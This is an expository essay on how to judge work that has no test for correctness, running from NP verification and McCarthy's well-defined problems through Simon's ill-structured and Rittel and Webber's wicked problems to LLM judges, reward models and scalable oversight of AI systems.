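# Judging work that has no test for correctness: fuzzy specifications in AI tasks

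## Problems that come with a test, and problems that do not

Some tasks come with a test that settles whether an answer is right. For example, everyone who carefully checks a completed sudoku against the rules will reach the same result. Other tasks, such as writing an essay, have no such test. A teacher has to form an opinion of the essay, and two equally competent teachers may disagree.

People now ask AI systems for both kinds of work, and the companies that build those systems have to train and evaluate them on both. They can run a test where one exists, but otherwise they need a judge, which may be a person, a panel or another AI model. The judge's verdict may be a score, an acceptance or rejection, or a preference between two pieces of work. It is hard to know how far to trust such verdicts, so it helps to start with the easier case, in which correctness doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.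 Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation problems require, has an exact definition of checking a solution.

### What checking a solution means

Write x for an instance of a problem and y for a proposed solution, both as strings of symbols. A relation R is a set of pairs (x, y); here it contains exactly the pairs in which y solves x. Complexity theorists call R an NP relation if it meets two conditions. Solutions have to be short, so that merely reading one does not take too long: for some fixed number k, a solution to x has at most |x|^k symbols, where |x| is the length of x. And there has to be a fast procedure that takes x and y and decides whether the pair belongs to R. "Fast" means in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that stays below some fixed power of the length of the input, give or take a constant. (The letters NP stand for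 "nondeterministic polynomial time", after an older definition in terms of machines that may have more than one possible move.)

Cook, in *The P versus NP Problem*, the official description of that problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize, puts the pieces together in one line. A yes-or-no question about x belongs to the class NP if there are such an R and k for which

the answer for x is yes ⟺ there is a y with |y| ≤ |x|^k and R(x, y).

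Such a y is a certificate for x, and the fixed yes-or-no test that decides R(x, y) is a verification predicate. Polynomial time is only a rough stand-in for "practical", since, as Cook points out, a program that needs n^100 steps would never finish even at n = 10.

Subset sum is a good small example. The problem is whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. For example, the list might be 4, 11, 17, 23, 38 and the target 59, and somebody might propose 4, 17 and 38. To check the proposal, one confirms that the three numbers are in the list, adds them (4 + 17 = 21, 21 + 38 = 59) and compares the result with the target. Even a proposal with all five numbers takes only four additions and a comparison. Finding the answer without a hint means searching the possible subsets. Each number is either in or out, so there are 2^5 = 32 subsets, counting the empty one, and exactly one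 adds up to 59.

With five numbers, the search is easy. With 100 numbers, checking an answer still takes at most 99 additions, but there are about 1.3 × 10^30 subsets, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Faster methods exist, but nobody has found one whose running time is polynomial in the length of the input.

NP requires a quick way to check a right answer when one exists, but not a quick way to prove that none exists. With a target of 60, for example, no subset of the five numbers adds up to the target, and no single proposed subset is enough to show this.

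The P versus NP question is whether problems that have a fast check are ever really harder to solve than to check. P is the class of problems that a procedure can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions a procedure can check in polynomial time. In the textbook *Computational Complexity*, Goldreich explains "P different from NP" as meaning that solving a problem is sometimes significantly harder than checking a solution to it. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

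### The same definition, applied to an essay

Now take the request "Write a good essay on whether the printing press caused the Reformation". The question can serve as x and the essay as y, since both are strings of symbols. A limit of 2,000 words satisfies the length condition.

In subset sum, the words "add up to the target" define R. They determine whether each pair of a list and a proposal belongs to the relation, even before anyone has proposed anything. A request for a good essay doesn't define R, because the word "good" doesn't determine which pairs of questions and essays belong. Many such relations exist, since any set of pairs is a relation in the mathematical sense. One contains the essays that a particular historian would admire, and another contains the essays that would earn top marks at a particular school. The request doesn't settle which relation the person has in mind, and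 quite possibly the person has none in mind.

Without a fixed relation, the other condition fails too, because a procedure would have nothing to decide. The halting problem, by contrast, has a fixed relation that is hard to decide. The problem is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Every program either stops or does not, so each case has a correct answer, yet Alan Turing proved that no procedure gives the correct answer in all cases. The essay lacks the relation itself. Essays may well have a real quality that exists apart from anybody's verdict, but that alone does not supply R, since one would still have to say what the quality is, how much of it is enough, and how to tell.

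A program can test parts of the request by counting the words and checking whether each quotation appears in the book the essay cites for it. These checks are worth running because they can rule out some bad essays, but an essay can pass all of them and still be muddled or dull.

We can satisfy every part of the definition by choosing a judge and letting R contain the pairs to which it gives at least eight points out of ten, but this changes the problem. If the judge is an AI model whose parameters never change and whose output involves no chance, R is a fixed relation, and running the model decides it quickly. However, the problem has changed from "write a good essay" to "find a text to which this model gives at least eight points". Such a text is a correct solution to the new problem even if every other reader thinks it poor, and a different judge would have produced a different problem.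 The verdict now defines what counts as correct, rather than measuring whether the work meets a separate specification.

Cook finds the same gap when he describes what would follow if someone proved that P equals NP and found a practical algorithm. A computer could then find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length, because computers can recognise formal proofs quickly. He says the same could apply to designing aeroplane wings, forming physical theories and even composing music, to the extent that one can find an efficient algorithm for recognising a good result. He calls finding such an algorithm a fundamental problem in artificial intelligence. So even a machine that solved every NP problem instantly would be no use for the essay until somebody supplied the recogniser, though he adds that such a machine would make it easier to test theories of what the recogniser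 should be.

### McCarthy's definition and the Dartmouth proposal

Researchers knew about the limitation before artificial intelligence was a field. In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, McCarthy set out to design a machine for solving "well-defined intellectual problems", by which he meant problems that have a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may either reject a wrong one or run forever. This standard is looser than NP, which came nearly two decades later, because McCarthy put no limit on how long the test could take to confirm a correct solution.

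Since a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) can carry out any such test, McCarthy could restate every well-defined problem as finding an input for which a function gives a required output. In the subset-sum example, the function returns the sum of a subset, and the problem is to find a subset whose sum is 59. A machine can search for a solution by trying all possible inputs in order until one gives the right output. Because the function may never finish on some inputs, the machine gives each one a limited number of steps and returns to it later with a higher limit. This method finds a solution if there is one, but McCarthy thought it hopelessly inefficient. He compared it to looking for the proof of a conjecture by going through "all possible English essays". Each essay would still be tested, but only as a proof and not for its quality as an essay.

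He also complained that such methods "have no concept of partial success". A yes-or-no test gives the same result for a near miss as for nonsense, though telling them apart would help guide the search.

McCarthy's paper ends by stating the limitation: "Not every worthwhile problem is well-defined". His example is a problem with more or less satisfactory answers, where one cannot decide in a reasonable time whether the answer in hand could be better. Writing an essay is a familiar case, since the writer often can't tell whether it needs another draft.

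In his *Commentary on "The inversion ..."* (1982), McCarthy says he wrote the paper in the summer of 1952, four years before it was published, to clarify the meaning of the word "problem". He recalled that the idea had not seemed promising even at the time, and that he spent most of his effort on methods that used knowledge of facts about the world, which he could not yet make definite enough to publish. He could say something exact about the more limited case of a problem that comes with a test.

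The definition predates the paper. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave it in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which asked for support for the workshop that historians usually treat as the start of the field. Under the size of calculations, one of seven topics on their list, they explain that a problem is well-defined if one can "test mechanically" whether a proposed answer is valid. They too mention trying every answer, and dismiss it as inefficient. They offer no mechanical test for the use of language, the forming of abstractions or creativity, which are also on the list. They suggest that creative thinking may differ from competent but unimaginative thinking by some randomness guided by intuition, but do not say how anyone would recognise the creative result.

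Later writers tried to say more exactly what problems without a test lack. For example, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described "ill-structured" problems, and Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who worked on design and planning, described "wicked" ones.

### Four pieces of work without a test

AI researchers now tend to speak of crisp and fuzzy tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the two as ends of a spectrum. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the correct answers. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the output. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, although hardly anyone could write down the rule they use.

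The essay on the printing press is one example of a fuzzy task, and three others sit usefully beside it.

A research group may have to decide whether to spend the next two years learning to read an AI system's intentions from its internal workings or developing better tests of its behaviour. The choice between the two programmes is fuzzy, even if each experiment within them is crisp. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the important fuzzy tasks because it requires judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the whole collection is broad enough.

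A city council asks for a policy memo on whether to charge drivers for entering the centre. An analyst can check the memo's arithmetic, but there is no similar way to check whether it gives the right weight to shopkeepers, commuters and people with asthma, who will disagree about what that weight should be.

Lastly, suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether to accept a job abroad while a parent is ill, and wants a helpful answer. Here even x is incomplete, because what would help depends on facts about the person that may not be in the question. Two people could send the same words and need different replies.

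### Judges inside AI training

Developers increasingly use AI to judge work of this sort. An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that is given the request, the piece of work and usually some instructions about what to look for, and returns a score or a preference. A reward model is more specialised. Developers train it on a large set of past verdicts, typically people's choices between two answers to the same request, to predict, as a single number, how well a new answer would be judged.

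Reinforcement learning is a training method that uses such numbers. The system produces an output and receives a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make outputs with high rewards more likely. CeSIA's *Oversight*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from wins and losses. An algorithm can determine these from the board, so the reward needs no judge. The chapter contrasts Go with summarising texts, where readers differ over what makes a summary interesting. The usual remedy there is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare outputs, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the language model then trains against the reward model. Numerical scores can also rank two bad essays, which McCarthy found his yes-or-no tests could not do, and so training can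 favour the better one.

All of this assumes that the judge can tell better work from worse. That may seem a modest assumption when the judge could do the work alone, but it is a large one in plans for overseeing AI systems that are more capable than the people in charge of them. These plans are called scalable oversight, and CeSIA says they need verification to be easier than generation, because people must be able to assess work they could not have produced. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, gave the same principle as one of his five reasons for optimism. Jan Leike was then leading work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He proposed building a system that could make more progress on alignment than people can, and he held that "evaluation is easier than generation" in many domains, including alignment research.

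If P differs from NP, at least one problem with a fast test has no fast method of solution. That would not imply anything about work that has no test, such as a research direction. It therefore does not support the argument in CeSIA's chapter that, if P differs from NP, people might be able to delegate alignment research to AI models because they could check the solutions with comparative ease. The chapter's everyday examples also mix work that has a test with work that does not. Reading a football scoreboard is easier than playing well, and the rules of football define the score. Appraising an employee may also be easier than doing the job, but no rule defines the right appraisal.

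The claim that judging is easier than doing needs evidence about particular judges and particular kinds of work, and researchers disagree about how well the evidence supports it. The answer matters because in the later stages of automated alignment research, as Bowkis and colleagues sketch them, AI agents propose the research directions and write up the case that the next system is safe, while human researchers evaluate this work, much as a funding body evaluates the results of a grant. This division of labour has already partly begun. Leike (2026) reported in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's Claude was writing almost all the research code, and thought fuzzy tasks such as applying research taste might become the bottleneck.

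## Finding out what makes a task hard to check

Before choosing a judge for work that has no test, it helps to work out why it has none, because different causes call for different remedies. More time and money will help if checking the work is merely expensive, but money won't settle whose wishes should count if the people affected want different things. Two papers from 1973 are attempts to describe what such problems lack. Herbert Simon wanted to know whether computers could solve them, and Rittel and Webber wanted to know why city planners kept failing to.

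### Simon's well-structured problems

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, pointed out that "ill structured" is a leftover category, like "UFO". People call something in the sky a UFO when they can't explain it, and they call a problem ill structured when its structure lacks definition in some respect. To describe such problems more positively, he began with their opposite. A problem is well structured, he proposed, to the extent that it has some or all of these characteristics:

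1. A definite criterion exists by which to test whatever solution somebody proposes, and a machine could carry out the test.
2. At least one "problem space" can represent the starting point, the goal and every state that the solver might reach or consider on the way.
3. The space can also represent the moves from one state to another, including moves that the solver considers but the rules forbid.
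4. It can represent any knowledge that the solver can acquire about the problem.
5. If solving the problem means acting on the outside world, the representation reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

A sudoku comes close to having all six. A partly filled grid is a state, writing a digit in a square is a move, and the rules supply the criterion.

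The first characteristic resembles McCarthy's test for proposed solutions, and the sixth adds the requirement that somebody can run the test in practice. The fifth also matters for checking, because if the solution is a plan, a judge who reads it is relying on a prediction of what will happen when somebody carries it out.

Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem is designing a house without using a ready-made design. At the start, the architect has no definite criterion for testing a design, let alone a mechanical way to apply one. Nobody could list every structure and material the architect might consider; Simon's examples include geodesic domes, ice and camel's hides. Drawings and models predict the finished building only roughly. Simon notes that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which Wright presumably didn't intend.

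Simon explains how architects design houses anyway. The client supplies a few requirements, such as the number of rooms and a budget. The architect remembers others as the work goes on, and divides the house into parts and smaller parts. When he reaches the heating system, he can recall or look up how quickly heat escapes through the walls, and that the system should keep the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside. He then has a test for that part of the design. So at any moment the architect is working on a fairly well-structured problem, although the house as a whole is not one. Simon found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords agreed on speed, guns and armour in general terms, and some fourteen departments then settled the details, each working on a problem it knew how to handle.

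He also argued that supposedly well-structured problems are less well structured than they look. In chess, the "best move" is well defined in principle, but no machine can search far enough to find it in most positions. A program therefore looks for the move that scores highest on an approximate formula, and it can find that move and still lose the game. Letting a fixed AI model's score define a good essay likewise replaces the original problem with a different, exact one. Simon concluded that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague, and that most problems in the world are ill-structured ones that people then formalise so that a solver can work on them.

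He therefore saw no reason why computers should need a new kind of problem solving. One component would work on the current well-structured problem, as an early program called the General Problem Solver already did. Another would search a large memory for relevant requirements and ideas, and revise the problem whenever it found any. He thought existing programs mainly lacked the large memory. Today's language models lend this some support. They draw on an enormous amount of stored knowledge, and they can write a passable essay or memo even though nobody has supplied a test for one.

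However, Simon was explaining how to produce a solution, so his explanation is less help in judging one. He admitted that a later decision can undo an earlier one without the architect noticing, and that some requirements may never come to mind. An architect who never thinks about noise can design a house that passes every test he remembers but has thin walls. A judge who goes through an essay with a checklist can likewise miss a flaw that the list doesn't cover.

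### Rittel and Webber's wicked problems

Rittel and Webber wrote *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) when Americans were protesting against the work of planners, teachers and highway engineers. They thought these professions were wrong to imitate science and engineering, where most problems are "tame". Someone solving an equation or looking for a checkmate in five moves has a clear aim and can tell whether they have achieved it. They called planning problems "wicked", meaning tricky or malignant rather than morally bad. Their examples include where to put a freeway, whether to adjust a tax rate, how to change a school curriculum and what to do about crime.

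They list ten properties of wicked problems, and five of these bear directly on checking.

A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because how people describe it depends on how they think of solving it. Rittel and Webber use poverty as an example. If poverty comes from a lack of skills, the problem lies partly in the schools, and if it comes from poor health, it lies partly in the health services. Each description suggests a remedy. The policy memo on charging drivers has the same difficulty. If the trouble in the city centre is too many cars, a charge is an obvious answer, but if the trouble is slow buses, the council might do better to buy more buses. A judge of the memo therefore has to decide both whether it describes the right problem and whether its proposal would work.

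Wicked problems also have no stopping rule. Someone solving an equation knows when the job is done, but a planner can always try to improve a plan. Planners stop because they run out of time, money or patience, so a finished plan is no evidence that they found the best option, or even looked very hard for it.

Solutions to a wicked problem are good or bad, not true or false. Chemists who know the accepted criteria can independently check a proposed structure for a compound, and will normally agree. With a wicked problem, many people are equally entitled to judge the solution, and nobody has the power to set a rule that decides who is correct. Their verdicts differ with their interests and values, so disagreement isn't necessarily a failure of judgement. The shopkeeper and the person with asthma may both understand the memo and still want different things from the city's streets.

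There is also no immediate or ultimate test of a policy. Its effects last for years, and later ones may outweigh earlier ones, so a scheme that looked like a success might turn out to be worse than doing nothing. Nobody can trace all the consequences in advance, or within any limited period afterwards. The council could evaluate the charge after three years, but the choice of three years would affect the verdict.

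Finally, every attempt at a solution has lasting consequences. A wrong guess at a subset-sum problem wastes a little time, and the solver can try another. A city can't build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it, because by then the money is spent and people's lives have changed. Rittel and Webber add that an experimental curriculum still affects its pupils when they are adults. McCarthy's method of trying every possible answer, which is hopelessly slow but harmless on problems like subset-sum, would do harm here.

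The other five properties have more to do with finding and justifying solutions. There is no complete list of possible solutions or permitted actions. Every wicked problem is essentially unique, since a feature it doesn't share with earlier cases may turn out to matter most. It may also be a symptom of another problem. People can explain a wicked problem in several ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy. Finally, the planner "has no right to be wrong", because planners answer for the consequences, while scientists aren't blamed for a hypothesis that later fails.

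Competing explanations also make the evidence hard to interpret. Rittel and Webber imagine a city that blames street crime on a shortage of police and hires more officers. Arrests go up, but so do offences. A critic can say the plan failed, and a supporter can reply that offences would have risen even faster without it, that it is too soon to tell, or that the arrests are the success. No one can rerun the same years without the extra officers to find out who is right.

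### Where the two accounts disagree

Rittel and Webber use chess as an example of a tame problem, while Simon uses it to show that even games are partly ill structured. To some extent they are talking about different problems, because finding a checkmate in five moves is much more limited than playing a whole game against an opponent who may do something unexpected.

A deeper disagreement concerns where the difficulty comes from. Simon traces it largely to the solver, whose memory is huge but who can use only a little of it at a time. He defines a "practicable" amount of computation relative to the solver's power, so a problem may be ill structured for one machine and well structured for a stronger one. Rittel and Webber trace much of it to society, where groups hold different values and there is no theory for deciding which group should prevail. They also regard setting up the problem as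 the hard part. A computer can find the optimum once somebody has fixed the options, the constraints and the measure of success, but that person has already made the most important decisions.

Suppose the solver had unlimited computing power and could predict every consequence of every option. Chess would no longer be difficult. The city council would know exactly how a charge would affect traffic, trade and asthma attacks, but it would still have to decide how many lost sales to accept for one fewer trip to hospital. Rittel and Webber seem right on this point. Simon's method of remembering requirements and breaking up the task doesn't help much here, because an analyst can use it to avoid overlooking shopkeepers but not to decide how much weight to give them.

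Goel and Pirolli (1989) raise a different objection to Simon in *Motivating the Notion of Generic Design*, a study of how designers think. They argue that if a problem's structure depends on the solver's attitude to it, almost anything could count as a design problem. They look instead at the circumstances in which designers work, and list eight typical features. For example, feedback from the world is limited or takes hours to months to arrive, mistakes have consequences, and answers are "neither right nor wrong, only better or worse". They think this last feature explains why designers rely on personal standards to evaluate their work and decide when to stop. Their evidence was twelve recordings of people thinking aloud as they worked on tasks in architecture, mechanical engineering and the design of teaching materials. That is a small basis for a claim about all design, but an outsider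 can at least observe the features they list.

Goel and Pirolli did not require every design task to have all eight features. Architecture has them all. Writing departs from them slightly, because a writer produces the finished work rather than a specification for someone else to build, and playing a game departs from them a great deal. "Wicked" should also be treated as a matter of degree. Several later scholars of public policy, including Guy Peters, John Alford and Brian Head, have criticised the term for lumping together problems that are wicked to different extents.

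Rittel and Webber's own examples support the criticism. They put locating a freeway and adjusting a tax rate in the same class, but a government can change a tax rate again next year much more easily than it can move a freeway. They say that every wicked problem is essentially unique, yet cities that are thinking of charging drivers can learn something from cities that have tried it. And if no evaluation counts until the last consequence has occurred, then nobody has ever been able to call a policy a success or a failure, which would make it hard to learn from any of them.

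They could reply that they called their contrast between tame and wicked problems a "cartoon", so they may not have expected every case to fit it. They could also say that a policy such as a tax is less reversible than it looks, because people make plans around it and undoing it creates another contested problem. And they considered it morally objectionable to treat a wicked problem as tame, or to tame it too early, which an analyst who ranks problems by degree of wickedness may be tempted to do. That risk is a good reason to be careful, but a judge can still ask which of the properties a particular task has.

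### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

AI researchers use "fuzzy" somewhat as planners use "wicked", and it too covers a wide range of tasks. Bowkis and colleagues, who credit Leike with the idea of a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, also divide fuzzy tasks by how hard they are to supervise. Some, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, are easy to supervise, but in the hard ones human judgement is systematically flawed. Their example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

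Disagreement among experts is a sign that a task is fuzzy. But experts can also agree and be wrong, as physicists once were about the aether, so agreement doesn't prove that a task is easy to supervise.

Adding reviewers reduces the effect of independent errors, but not of systematic ones. Suppose 16 reviewers each score a research proposal out of ten, and their errors are independent, with a typical size (standard deviation) of 2 points. The error in their average then has a standard deviation of 2/√16 = 0.5 points. Now suppose all 16 also overrate confident writing by 1.5 points. Their average for a confidently written proposal will be about 1.5 points too high, and the same would be true with a thousand such reviewers.

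Tasks that look crisp can have fuzzy parts. Bowkis and colleagues give automated red teaming, in which AI agents try to get another system to misbehave, as one example. The agents' code either runs or does not, but somebody still has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and what a particular response means. Bowkis and colleagues think fuzzy tasks are especially common in alignment research. Researchers who want a more capable model can measure it on a benchmark, change the training and measure it again, but they can't safely find out whether a very capable model would do serious harm by giving it the chance. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how much the substitutes reveal.

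### Why "hard to verify" covers several different things

People who work on AI also call some tasks "hard to verify". The phrase has the defect Simon found in "ill structured", because it groups tasks by what they lack. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on evaluating AI capabilities, gives two reasons a task may be hard to evaluate. The goal may be unclear, or it may be hard to tell whether anyone has achieved a clear goal. The essay argues that existing evaluations include too few of these tasks and that long software projects contain more of them. If so, good results on the evaluations may overstate how well a system would do on the projects.

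A task can be hard to check for one of the two reasons and not the other. The number of subsets of a list of 100 numbers that add up to a given target doesn't depend on anybody's opinion, but no one knows a generally fast way to confirm a proposed count. A short poem takes a minute to read, but no amount of further checking will establish as a fact that it is beautiful. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) leaves artistic tasks out of the verification problem to keep it tractable. That is reasonable for somebody who wants to know whether a language model's answer is correct, but a developer who trains a system to write poems still needs some way of judging them.

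*Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives a finer division, with five properties that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many checks can run at the same time, the results have little noise, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. A task can have some of these properties without the others. A program that checks formal proofs is fast and exact, but by itself it gives no credit for a proof that is nearly right. A teacher can rank thirty essays, but the work is slow, and the same teacher might rank them differently the next day.

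How checkable a task looks can depend on who attempts it. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes an experiment that gave one task, reproducing a piece of research, to 12 language models spanning three years. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that a check would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable. A single task is weak evidence for a general trend, but the result fits Simon's view that structure depends partly on the solver. It is also a reason to revisit tasks that nobody can check today.

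### Six questions to ask about a task

Taken together, these distinctions suggest six things that can make work hard to judge.

A task may be hard to check because its goal is unclear. A quick way to find out is to show the person who made the request two very different pieces of work and ask which is closer to what they wanted. If they can't say, a judge will have to guess at the goal.

A task may be hard to check because people disagree about values. Each person may have a clear goal, but their goals differ. The sign of this is that they would still disagree even if they agreed about all the facts and consequences.

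A task may be hard to check because checking takes a lot of time, money or expertise, though enough of these would settle the matter. The result may be delayed, so that part of the evidence doesn't exist yet and more money or expertise can't produce it. Or the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise, may be unobservable, as with the city that hired more police. In that case, waiting will show what happened but not whether the decision caused it.

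Lastly, the judges may be biased, meaning they tend to err in the same direction. This is the hardest problem for them to notice, because judges who share a bias will agree with one another.

The table applies the six questions to the essay, the research direction, the policy memo and the advice about a job abroad. The entries are rough judgements about typical cases.

| | Essay on the printing press | Choice of research direction | Memo on charging drivers | Advice on the job abroad |
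|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unclear goal** | Yes: "good" could mean original, accurate or well written | Partly: the aim is safer AI, but what counts as progress is unclear | Partly: the aim could be less traffic, cleaner air or more revenue | Yes: the question may not say what the person cares about |
| **Contested values** | A little: readers have different tastes | A little: researchers differ over which risks matter most | Very much: some residents gain and others lose | Somewhat: the person and the parent may want different things |
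| **Costly check** | Moderate: a historian may need hours to check the claims | High: a serious trial takes a team two years | High: forecasts need traffic data and modelling | Moderate: the judge would need to learn about the person's life |
| **Delayed result** | Hardly: the whole essay is there to read | Yes: often by years | Yes: often by years | Yes: by months or years |
| **Unobservable counterfactual** | No: its quality doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise | Yes: the group won't see what the other programme would have found | Yes: though similar cities allow a rough comparison | Yes: the person can't both go and stay |
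| **Biased judge** | Likely: fluent prose can hide a weak argument | Likely: reviewers may favour familiar ideas | Likely: judges may favour people like themselves | Likely: advice can please because it agrees with the person |

The four tasks are all fuzzy, but they need different kinds of help. The teacher who set the essay could remove much of the difficulty by explaining what "good" means. A similar explanation wouldn't help the research group much, because its main problem is that the evidence arrives late and covers only the programme it chose. The council should probably pay for a better traffic forecast, but it would still need a legitimate way to decide between residents. The chatbot can often improve its advice just by asking the person a question first.

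The table also shows why it is risky to treat every disagreement as noise. Averaging two reviewers' scores makes sense if they disagree because one of them was tired. But if two residents disagree because one owns a shop and the other has asthma, the average is a compromise between them, which may or may not be fair.

### How well the wicked model fits AI tasks

Rittel and Webber's description fits the memo best. The memo has no single correct formulation, the people affected can reasonably judge the policy differently, and the city can't undo all of its effects. The description partly fits the research direction, because the group can't get the two years back, but it can review its progress after six months and change course. The description fits the advice in another way, since the person deciding may get only one attempt, but many other people face similar decisions, and a developer could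 learn something from how theirs turned out.

The essay is a poor fit because a student can write another draft, and an AI system can write fifty. A bad draft that nobody relies on does almost no harm, and a judge can read two essays side by side but can't compare two futures of the same city. Much of the fuzzy work people give AI systems, such as summaries, emails, explanations and title suggestions, is like the essay. The requests recur in similar forms, the stakes of each are low, and the user can reject the answer and ask again.

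Repetition makes judges easier to study. A developer can give the same hundred summaries to several judges, find out where they disagree, and have a specialist examine the doubtful ones. Somebody who had classified the task as "wicked" might have decided too soon that there was nothing to measure. However, repetition doesn't supply the missing criterion. A system that produces a million summaries and receives a verdict on each learns a great deal about the judge, but it learns about the quality of summaries only as far as the judge can recognise it.

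Small harms can also add up. If a chatbot gives one person slightly bad advice about looking after a parent, the damage is limited, but the same bias in every conversation could affect a very large number of families.

Some AI tasks do have the features that worried Rittel and Webber most. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in most sciences, later work has often corrected earlier mistakes. They argue that researchers can't rely on this when assessing whether a very capable AI system is safe to deploy, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead to a catastrophe before anyone finds the error. Anyone judging such an assessment faces nearly every difficulty in the table at once and may get only one attempt.

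## Deciding what the judge's verdict stands for

Suppose a history teacher gives a student's essay on the printing press eight out of ten. The eight may be the student's mark because the school accepts whatever number the teacher writes down. It may be an estimate of how good the essay is, in which case it could be too high or too low. Or it may be the teacher's quick guess at the mark she would give after a weekend reading the essay's sources.

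In these uses, the verdict serves as a ruling, a measurement or a forecast. The claim "this essay is easy to check" means something different in each case and almost nothing in one of them.

### Whether there is a right answer to miss

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked when a fair procedure guarantees a fair result, and distinguished three cases. In perfect procedural justice, people know beforehand what a fair result is, and the procedure is sure to produce it. For example, if several people want equal shares of a cake, they can let one person cut it and take the last piece. A criminal trial is a case of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is clear, since the court should convict the defendant only if he is guilty, but no set of legal rules always achieves this. Gambling is a case of pure procedural justice, because nobody can say beforehand who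 ought to win, and whoever wins an honest game has won fairly.

Addition is sure to show whether a subset-sum answer is correct. People usually talk about essays and policy memos as if they too had a correct verdict, though one the judge can get wrong. But if a developer defines success as the judge's score, the score can't be wrong, because there is no separate standard to compare it with.

The switch is easy to overlook because a verdict can be final in both cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart warned against this confusion in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, when he discussed the saying that the law is whatever the courts say it is. He compared courts with scorers. Players can keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and they usually agree. If they then appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final, a run the scorer records for a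 batsman who never moved will count. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, so the ruling is still a mistake.

Hart contrasted this with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer in that game can't make a mistake, because there is nothing to get right. A cricket player who says what the score is applies the same rule as the scorer, only unofficially, whereas a player in scorer's discretion can only predict what the scorer will say. Hart added that a few bad rulings don't stop a match from being cricket, but if they become frequent and the players accept them, the game has turned into scorer's discretion.

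The word "discretion" can cause the same confusion. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) sets out three senses that Ronald Dworkin, one of Hart's critics, distinguished. A decision may require judgement, it may be closed to review, or no standard may bind the person who makes it. A sergeant told to pick the five most experienced men has to use his judgement, while a sergeant told to pick any five men has no standard to follow. A teacher who marks an essay needs judgement, and the school may allow no appeals, but neither fact means that she may give any mark she likes. *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* (Shaw) analyses a 1956 essay in which Hart placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a definite rule. He thought of it as reasoned and constrained, which is a fair description of careful marking.

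So before asking whether a judge is reliable, it is worth asking what would count as a mistake by that judge.

### The verdict as a ruling

If the verdict is a ruling, it makes the work good, as when an AI model's score defined a good essay. For any request x and piece of work y,

R(x, y) holds ⟺ the judge accepts y as a response to x.

If the judge's verdict defines success, checking a work takes one query to the judge, and the answer can't be wrong because there is nothing else for it to match. If the same judge might give different verdicts on different days, the definition also has to specify which one counts, but that only requires choosing a convention. Every task with a judge is easy to check in this sense, even writing a plan for world peace, so the claim that a task is easy to check is trivial. Finding a work that the judge will accept is still hard, and anyone who tries is in the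 same position as the players in scorer's discretion.

Psychologists have used a similar definition since 1982, when Teresa Amabile introduced the consensual assessment technique. It treats a product as creative to the extent that suitable judges, working independently, agree that it is. In the procedure described in *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011), researchers ask people to make something open-ended, such as a collage, a poem or a story. Judges familiar with that kind of work then rate each piece without training, criteria or discussion. They compare the pieces with one another rather than with the greatest works of their kind, and each judge sees them in a different random order. When researchers try a new kind of task, they also ask for ratings of technical quality, and perhaps of beauty, to check whether the judges distinguish creativity from these qualities.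 Finally, they measure how far the judges agree. Jeffries (2012), in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, points out that the judges need not know why a piece is creative, as long as they agree that it is.

Hennessey and her co-authors define creativity as a novel and appropriate response to an open-ended task. They use this definition for theory but don't give it to the judges, because they think it may be impossible to state the ultimate criteria for recognising creative work. This is sensible for an experiment, since a researcher who wants to know whether deadlines make people less creative can compare the ratings of two groups without first settling what creativity is.

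The technique doesn't quite supply a relation R, though. Judges rate each poem against the others, so the same poem could come near the top of a weak batch and near the bottom of a strong one. Its standing therefore depends on the batch and the panel as well as on x and y. If the judges disagree, there may be no result at all. *Beyond New and Appropriate* (Kaufman and Baer, 2012) describes a study of children's musical compositions in which the three composers acting as judges disagreed, so the researcher couldn't use their ratings. If agreement is what makes a piece creative, then relative to that panel there was no answer to how creative the pieces were, and the composers hadn't failed to discover one.

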